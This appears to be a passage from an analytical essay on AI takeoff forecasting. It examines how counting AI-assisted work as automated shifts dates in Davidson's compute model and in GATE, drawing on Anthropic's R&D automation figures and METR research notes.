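Kokotajlo's forecast of rapid growth in uplift is compatible with a loop strength below 1. AI Futures Project puts the current growth of the Capabilities Index at 15 points a year, so under the forecast the excess of uplift over 1 would double about every six points. Even if all of the coding uplift counted as research effort, research effort would rise by about 5.5 percent per point at an uplift of 2 and about 10.5 percent at an uplift of 20. Both are below the 15 percent needed for the loop to sustain itself, so this simple trend could lead to an automated coder without self-sustaining acceleration. Growing budgets for staff and computing power would supply the rest of the growth in research effort.

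The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is very rough, as they say. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about AI use at Anthropic, published with a different model from the one in the comparison. The figure also covers only people's own work, which is just part of research, so the true increase in research effort is probably smaller. But an average over 16 points may hide a much stronger effect in the most recent ones. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, both of METR, write in a METR research note (2026) that the link from capabilities to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain one in the model. They don't think they can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

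Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating this link from spending. If extra copies of an AI can make up for lower quality, its effect on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI times a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. Even with the higher factor, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 percent threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1 to 10 percent or from 0.01 to 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues know of no data on the spending share itself.

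The spending method isn't well suited to assisted labor. A programmer who has no time to read more code gains nothing from extra copies of the AI, but she might save hours if the code had fewer mistakes. An estimate based on the cost of running the AI could therefore greatly understate the effect of better AI on her work.

Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that requires two processes, whose costs add up. If they cost the same and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing program run faster. This would produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the other process limits further progress. A single speed-up factor measured during the spurt would not show that the spurt will end.

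### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published both an automated share and a speed-up factor. Its R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

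In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. A modeler who needs an automated share would have to choose the level at which work counts as automated. The formulas from Davidson's toy economy, with ρ at −0.5, then give the research input compared with having no AI:

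| Work that counts as automated | Automated share | Research input if AI only keeps pace with people | Research input with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL5 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AL4 and above | 26% | 1.35 times | 2.5 times |
| AL3 and above | More than 90% | More than 10 times | More than 1,000 times |

The last row is clearly wrong, because people closely direct much of that work. The middle row seems more plausible, but the 1.35 requires Claude to do 26 percent of the tasks with no human time, leaving the staff to spend all of theirs on the other 74 percent. Someone supervises everything Claude leads, so that condition isn't met. The first row is correct under the usual definition of an automated task, although it leaves out any benefit from Claude's help.

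Readers could better estimate the speed-up from the index if Anthropic also published how much human time the tasks still take. Suppose the tasks Claude leads, 26 percent of the work, take 30 percent of the human time they used to, and the tasks it collaborates on, roughly another 64 percent, take 80 percent. The staff would then need 69 percent of their former time and could do 1.45 times as much. That speed-up is larger than if Claude had fully automated the 26 percent and helped with nothing else. If the tasks it leads took half the old time and collaboration saved nothing, the speed-up would be only 1.15.

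The two readings also imply different effects from more computing power. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Enough computing power to run 60,000 could double the work done if nobody had to supervise them, but if people do, the additional 30,000 help only as far as people have time to direct them and read the results.

Another difficulty is that the index covers the work Anthropic does now, while an automated share refers to a fixed list of tasks. If staff carry on with 100 units of work exactly as before, and Claude leads 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done, then Claude leads 26 percent of all the work without having taken over any of the old tasks. The extra experiments or internal tools may be valuable, but the index doesn't measure their value.

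The figures are also self-reported, and Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work carries risk. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data and systems comparable to its employees' access. The evaluators could check the ratings and perhaps also measure how long the supervisors spend.

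Anthropic's figures for speed are much higher than 1.35, though they measure something else. Besides the fourfold speed-up in its staff survey, the company reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, as the GitHub data on releases suggest. METR found that an earlier Anthropic survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, the way it framed the questions, and people's poor judgment of such things.

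Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes faster work at the company to handing more of AI development to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. If an engineer used to spend a fifth of her time on review and every change still needs as much review, she can't become more than five times as fast, even if AI writes the code instantly. The bottleneck is good evidence that much of the AI-written code is assisted labor, since automated work wouldn't have to wait for a reviewer.

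A randomized trial within a laboratory would be more informative than either the index or the surveys. Cunningham and colleagues want one that measures how much more productive researchers become when they get a more capable model. For example, a company could give some teams a new model a few weeks before the others and compare their progress on similar research. The result would include the time people spend checking, and no one would have to decide which tasks count as automated. It would still take several trials, with successive models, to find out whether the gain per point is rising towards 15 percent.

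## How the counting rule moves forecast dates

The rule for counting tasks affects three of the many guesses behind a forecast year for advanced AI. The first is when takeoff starts, because the start is defined as the point when a set percentage of tasks is automated. The second is how early AI begins to speed up the research that produces better AI. The third is how much work is already automated, which depends on whether AI-assisted work counts. Forecasters need that estimate to fit the model to the present.

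In Davidson's best-guess scenario from 2023, AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2044. He also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he found plausible. AI reaches that point by 2043 in half of them, before 2033 in a fifth, and after 2070 in another fifth. When he lowers the typical training requirement for full automation, a very uncertain input, from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median year moves almost ten years earlier, to 2034. The counting rule usually moves the date by less than that, with one exception at the end of this section.

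### Moving the start of takeoff

Davidson estimates that people's growing investments alone would raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that pace, crossing a FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years.

Now suppose AI assistance becomes worth as much as a 20 percent automated share when training runs are still ten times too small for AI to do 20 percent of tasks by itself. If assistance counts, takeoff starts two years earlier. If the extra output doesn't speed up AI progress, full automation still arrives in the same year, so takeoff lasts ten years instead of eight. (This is simple arithmetic on Davidson's pace, not a result from his model.)

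The AI is the same in both versions. The ten-year takeoff is two years longer only because it starts earlier, when AI still needs people for every task. In both versions, AI takes eight years to go from being able to replace people at a fifth of their work to being able to replace them at all of it.

The two-year figure also depends on the pace. Davidson estimates about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while companies can still devote a growing fraction of the world's chips to their largest training run, and about 0.4 later. One order of magnitude therefore takes between 1.4 and 2.5 years.

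It's less clear what assistance "worth 20 percent" means. By the earlier conversion formula, AI that cuts human time to 63 percent of its old level on half of all tasks raises output 1.25-fold. Automating 20 percent of tasks has the same effect if AI only keeps pace with people. But if computing power is unlimited, the same assistance is worth automating only 7 percent of tasks, and human time on the assisted tasks would have to fall to 22 percent of its old level for the assistance to be worth 20 percent. A modeler who counts assistance toward the milestone has to choose between these conversions, and the choice may well move the date by more than the two years in the example.

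### Assisted research and a wider FLOP gap

The end of takeoff moves too if AI speeds up AI research. Davidson compares his dates with those of Bio Anchors, an earlier framework by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the training compute for transformative AI partly from the computing done by brains and by evolution:

| Training compute for full automation (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Year in Bio Anchors | Year in Davidson's model |
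|---|---|---|---|
| About 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| About 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| About 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

(Davidson gives the difference in the last row as 8 years, so one of those figures is probably an error.) The comparison understates the difference, because Bio Anchors forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which is a lower bar than full automation.

Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI that falls short of full automation but already speeds up research and economic growth. He attributes about two more years to faster growth in spending on training. Some other features of his model make the dates later.

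With the compute required for full automation held fixed, a wider FLOP gap makes full automation arrive sooner but takeoff slower. The wider gap makes the first tasks easier to automate and leaves the last ones just as hard, so AI starts helping with research earlier.

A sketch with only two growth rates shows how the counting rule moves forecast dates. It starts in 2023 from a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Davidson's reference for what companies had already done, and puts full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP. Effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks, then by 0.8 a year, the average pace of Davidson's best-guess takeoff (four orders of magnitude in five years).

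| FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Years from 2023 until AI can do 20% of tasks | Length of takeoff (years) | Years from 2023 until AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 3.8 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 13 | 6.3 | 19.3 |
| 6 | 11 | 7.5 | 18.5 |

Each extra order of magnitude in the gap brings the start forward by two years and full automation forward by nine months. The sketch leaves out AI's help before it can do 20 percent of tasks, so it probably understates the effect on the date of full automation. Davidson says the number of years by which his model's forecast is earlier than Bio Anchors' is very sensitive to the gap.

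Counting work that people do with AI help has a similar effect to widening the gap, because it lowers the amount of compute at which AI starts to help researchers but doesn't change the amount needed for full automation. The dates should therefore change in the same directions as in the table, with takeoff starting earlier, lasting longer and ending somewhat earlier.

This also weakens one reason for expecting late dates. Davidson thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2060 unless the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow, because early AI would otherwise speed up the rest of the work. If AI can help researchers long before it can replace them, a narrow gap delays AGI less than his model implies.

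But assistance has a similar, weaker effect to widening the gap in Davidson's model. A wider gap gives AI more tasks that it can do alone, so more computing power adds to research without more researchers. An assisted researcher, though, still has to find time to read what the AI produced.

AI assistance with software research also speeds up only part of the growth in effective compute. In Davidson's model, after "wake up" and before AI automation contributes, software efficiency doubles every 2.2 years, while computing per dollar and total spending on computing each double about every three. Together these raise effective compute by about 0.34 orders of magnitude a year. (Davidson rounds this to 0.4 and expects progress in chips to speed up.) If AI assistance makes software improve 1.25 times as fast, effective compute grows by an order of magnitude in 2.7 years instead of 3.0. If software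 improves twice as fast, it takes 2.1 years.

Those savings of about three and ten months are on the high side, because a constant speed-up can't keep software improving faster forever. The AI assistance itself would have to keep improving.

For comparison, Davidson assumes that software for training AGI has been improving with a doubling time of 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields give one to two years. He says a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years, which is at least as much as moderate AI assistance would. Recent algorithmic progress already includes whatever help AI gave the people who made it, so a forecaster who fits the trend to recent years and then adds a separate term for assistance would count some of that help twice.

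### Fitting the model to the present

Davidson checks each simulation against what AI could do when he wrote. If the inputs imply that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research and development, he keeps the training requirement for full automation and redraws all the other inputs.

This check lowers the median FLOP gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens the median takeoff by about a year. This surprisingly large effect comes from the shape of his automation curve, on which AI can do about 1 percent of tasks at a point one and a half FLOP gaps below full automation. That point has to lie above the largest training run so far, because otherwise the model would imply that AI had already passed 1 percent.

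The table shows the widest gap that satisfies the 1 percent limit. The 2026 column assumes that the largest run has grown by half an order of magnitude a year, to about 10²⁶ FLOP, and that someone applying the check still finds less than 1 percent of the economy automated.

| Training compute for full automation (FLOP) | Widest gap in 2023 (orders of magnitude) | Widest gap in 2026 (orders of magnitude) |
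|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 10³³ | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 10³⁶ | 7.7 | 6.7 |

So the longer AI grows without replacing people, the narrower the gap has to be, and the faster the takeoff the model predicts. This inference is reasonable if AI does nothing useful in the meantime, but much weaker if AI is already helping with a large part of the work and only the counting rule keeps the share below 1 percent.

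A little AI assistance is enough to reach the limits. By the formulas from Davidson's toy economy, automating 5 percent of research tasks multiplies research input by 1.05 to 1.17, depending on how much AI is running. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI makes research labor at AI companies 1.7 times as productive, which is far above that range. For the whole economy, automating 1 percent of tasks raises output by only 1 to 3 percent.

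If a modeler counts assistance in the simulated share but leaves the limits alone, the check will discard even more scenarios with wide gaps. The consistent approach is to raise the limits to the current value of assistance, measured the same way as the simulated share. The check then keeps more scenarios with wide gaps, so the typical takeoff becomes slower and, for a given training requirement, full automation comes sooner.

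It would also make sense to discard simulations in which AI does too little. Davidson's check removes only those in which AI does too much, so it keeps a simulation in which the AI of 2023 is useless. By 2026 there is enough evidence about AI-assisted work to rule out such simulations, although the evidence on how much time AI saves is still poor.

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an essay about Davidson's model, disputes the 1 percent figure in a technical note. It argues that today's AI can clearly perform more than 1 percent of economically relevant tasks and perhaps just isn't deployed yet. If so, it argues, a modeler should apply the deployment delay to the whole curve, instead of showing little automation today and then assuming that everyone deploys AGI immediately. The objection is fair, but deployment may look slow partly because some AI isn't reliable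 enough to work without a person.

The essay also shows how much the early part of the curve matters. In its unmodified run of Davidson's model, world output starts growing by more than 10 percent a year in 2037. Another set of runs drops the model's built-in point for 1 percent automation, so the curve rises directly from zero today towards the points that the user sets, such as the one for 20 percent. In that set's baseline run, growth passes 10 percent a year in 2035, and its peak rises from 85 to 109 percent a year. The redrawn curve is the most likely reason for the two-year difference, because the baseline adds no other difficulty to automation.

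### Investment before automation

The counting rule can also change forecast dates by affecting investment, which Davidson's model ties to automation through the wake-up rule. Under that rule, investors wake up when AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. By the arithmetic above, that would happen around 2036 if the largest training run grows by half an order of magnitude a year from 2023.

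Investors increased AI spending without waiting for the wake-up Davidson expected. He put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars a year in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024, and by mid-2025 OpenAI's Stargate project alone had announced $500 billion in commitments. The figures cover somewhat different things, but going from $50 billion to $200 billion a year takes two doublings, or about six years at the pace Davidson expected after the wake-up.

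Revenue is a poor guide to whether the threshold has been reached. AI companies would have to earn roughly $500 billion in 2026 for their sales alone to imply that AI had automated 1 percent of tasks, and about $3 trillion to imply 6 percent. Davidson notes that AI may add more to GDP than its market size suggests, and for AI assistants the difference can be very large.

Suppose the translator earns $40 an hour, translates eight pages a day and pays $50 a month for her software. Saving 35 minutes a page is worth about $3,700 a month, or 75 times what she pays. If every customer got the same return, $40 billion a year in AI revenue would correspond to $3 trillion worth of saved work. Most customers surely do much worse, as the trials with programmers suggest. Still, the same revenue can come from automating a tiny share of work or from assisting with a great deal of it, and investors will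 pay for either if they expect it to grow.

A modeler could repair the rule in two ways. One is to let investment respond directly to revenue and investors' expectations, which would fit the early surge without assuming that AI had replaced anyone. The other is to count assistance towards the 6 percent. The first seems better, since a dollar of revenue buys as many chips whether it comes from AI that assists workers or AI that replaces them.

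### GATE's growth and automation dates

GATE produces very early dates because its planner foresees the benefits of automation. Potlogea and Ho, two members of the GATE team, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the default run has the world economy growing at 23 percent a year in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output and more than a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of actual spending on computing.

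Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists GATE's forecast as 30 percent annual growth by 2035, but quotes Ege Erdil, who started the project, as saying that he doesn't personally predict such growth for the United States within ten years. Epoch AI is less specific about automation. It wrote in its announcement of *GATE* that even under conservative assumptions, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

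The early growth requires far less than full automation. Potlogea and Ho find that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent when AI can do about 50 to 70 percent. If so, AI in the default run must be able to do roughly 30 percent of tasks by 2027. By GATE's formulas, that requires a training run nearly 5,000 times larger than the largest at the start of 2025. At the recent trend of 100,000-fold growth per decade, training runs would reach that size in about 2032.

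The team added three assumptions to slow growth in the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and workers never change tasks. With all three, the economy still grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and more than 30 percent a year around full automation. The first two assumptions reduce initial investment in AI from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far more than companies actually spend.

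Adding assistance to GATE would probably change these dates less than adding it to Davidson's model would. Because research in GATE depends on money alone, assistance could speed up AI progress only by making the economy richer. An extra 25 percent of output would matter little to a planner who has already raised AI investment a hundredfold.

The counting rule matters more for the point where GATE's automated share starts to rise. Epoch AI's default FLOP gap is 55 percent of the distance between the training runs of early 2025 and full automation, with a plausible range from about 40 to 80 percent. Including GATE's allowance for extra runtime compute, automation would start to rise after about eight years of trend growth if the gap is 40 percent, after about five years at the default, and immediately if it is 80 percent. Someone who counts AI assistance as the start of automation would choose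 a value near the top of this range, while there is good reason to choose a lower one if automation counts only once AI works alone.

### Capping the automated share

A model can allow for work that keeps needing people by capping automation below 100 percent. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports results from Davidson's model with such a cap. The cap is included because laws may reserve some tasks for people, such as judging a case in court, and customers may prefer a human athlete or doorman. Below the cap, larger training runs automate tasks as they do in the original model.

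| Highest share of tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output (per year) | Years of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | From 2037, without end |
| 80% | 44% | 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038 to 2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044 to 2049 |
| 20% | 6% | None |

If people keep 40 percent of tasks, fast growth is delayed by only a year and lasts about ten years, until the remaining human tasks hold the economy back. If people keep 60 percent, fast growth starts in 2044 and lasts barely five years, and if they keep 80 percent, it never happens.

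In another of the essay's variants, AI can eventually do everything, but some tasks need up to nine additional orders of magnitude of training compute. Double-digit growth still begins in 2037 or 2038, even when full automation follows 41 years later. So the date when growth takes off depends mostly on when AI can do the first half or so of tasks without people, and little on the hardest tasks.

Under a 60 percent ceiling, AI does 60 percent of tasks with no human time, so companies can keep expanding those tasks by buying chips. This is quite different from AI assisting with every task while people supply the last 40 percent of the effort. In Davidson's toy economy with unlimited AI, automating those tasks raises output almost 16-fold. If people still had to check the work on them, which took a tenth of the time the tasks used to take, output would rise only 3.2-fold.

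The ceiling also assumes that AI gives no help with the other 40 percent of tasks, which is too pessimistic. Where the law requires a human judge, the judge can still use AI to search the case file. If AI halved the human time spent on the reserved tasks, output in the toy economy would double again, to about 31 times its original level. The experiment is good evidence about tasks that AI can't help with, but it can't be used to date double-digit growth in a world where workers use AI.

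If AI only assists people, economic growth can reach 10 percent a year only if the assistance improves quickly. Suppose AI gradually halves the human time needed for every task in the economy, so that output doubles. If this takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth, just enough to raise the usual 3 percent to 10. If it takes twenty years, it adds 3.5 points. The extra growth stops when human time stops falling, and it would be smaller if the stock of machines and buildings stayed fixed.

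RAND, a policy research organization, has simulated a similar contrast between a "Tool World", where AI only ever assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can replace them completely. Annual growth is higher in Agent World by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. The average is higher because the difference is very large in some simulations. RAND treats the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits because the simulations assume that fully autonomous AI is safe and that companies deploy it successfully.

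### Counting unreliable AI as full automation

Counting assisted work as fully automated makes some forecast dates too early. This error can be much larger than the one from counting the work as zero, which makes dates too late.

By a crude count of the ratings by Mertens and colleagues, the AI models in their study matched an average worker on roughly 31 percent of all O*NET tasks. Entering this figure into GATE as the automated share would give growth of more than 20 percent a year. Yet those AI models came out in 2025 or earlier, and the world economy has recently grown by an average of about 3 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. Slow adoption explains part of the gap, but much of it must come from treating answers that someone has to check as if they needed no checking.

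The error also changes the forecast dates. Suppose a modeler decides that the AI of 2026, with training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, can do 20 percent of tasks. With Davidson's best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude, full automation needs only 10³⁰ FLOP. A takeoff of five years would end around 2031, thirteen years before his best guess. The modeler could instead keep the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP, but the gap would then be ten orders of magnitude, wider than anything Davidson finds plausible. At the average pace of his best-guess takeoff, full automation would arrive around 2038 or 2039, still earlier than his best guess.

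Leaving moderate AI assistance out of a model moves its forecast date for full automation later by months for each order of magnitude of progress, or by a year or two in total if AI helps throughout a long stretch. The delay would be longer if the speed-up from AI were larger and kept growing, but it would take a lot of assistance to shift the date as much as declaring that takeoff has already begun.

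Overcounting also affects the forecast date for the end of takeoff. On Mertens and colleagues' trend, the best AI reaches about 90 percent success by 2030 but nearly 100 percent only around 2035. A modeler who counts tasks as automated at 90 percent could therefore be about five years early. Some tasks don't need near-perfect success, since human workers also make mistakes and software can catch some errors automatically. For those tasks 2030 may be about right, but a translation that someone has to sign for may take longer to automate.

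The same question applies to newer forecasts. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios for the years up to 2030 in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. That growth rate lies between the peak rates in the capped version of Davidson's model with ceilings of 40 and 60 percent.

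Counting work that people do with AI help could make an economy look as if it had passed the extreme scenario even if its growth were far below 15 percent. Claude already leads or collaborates on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's own AI research and development. If an economy had similar figures but people still had to direct and check most of the work, growth would depend on how quickly their time per task was falling.
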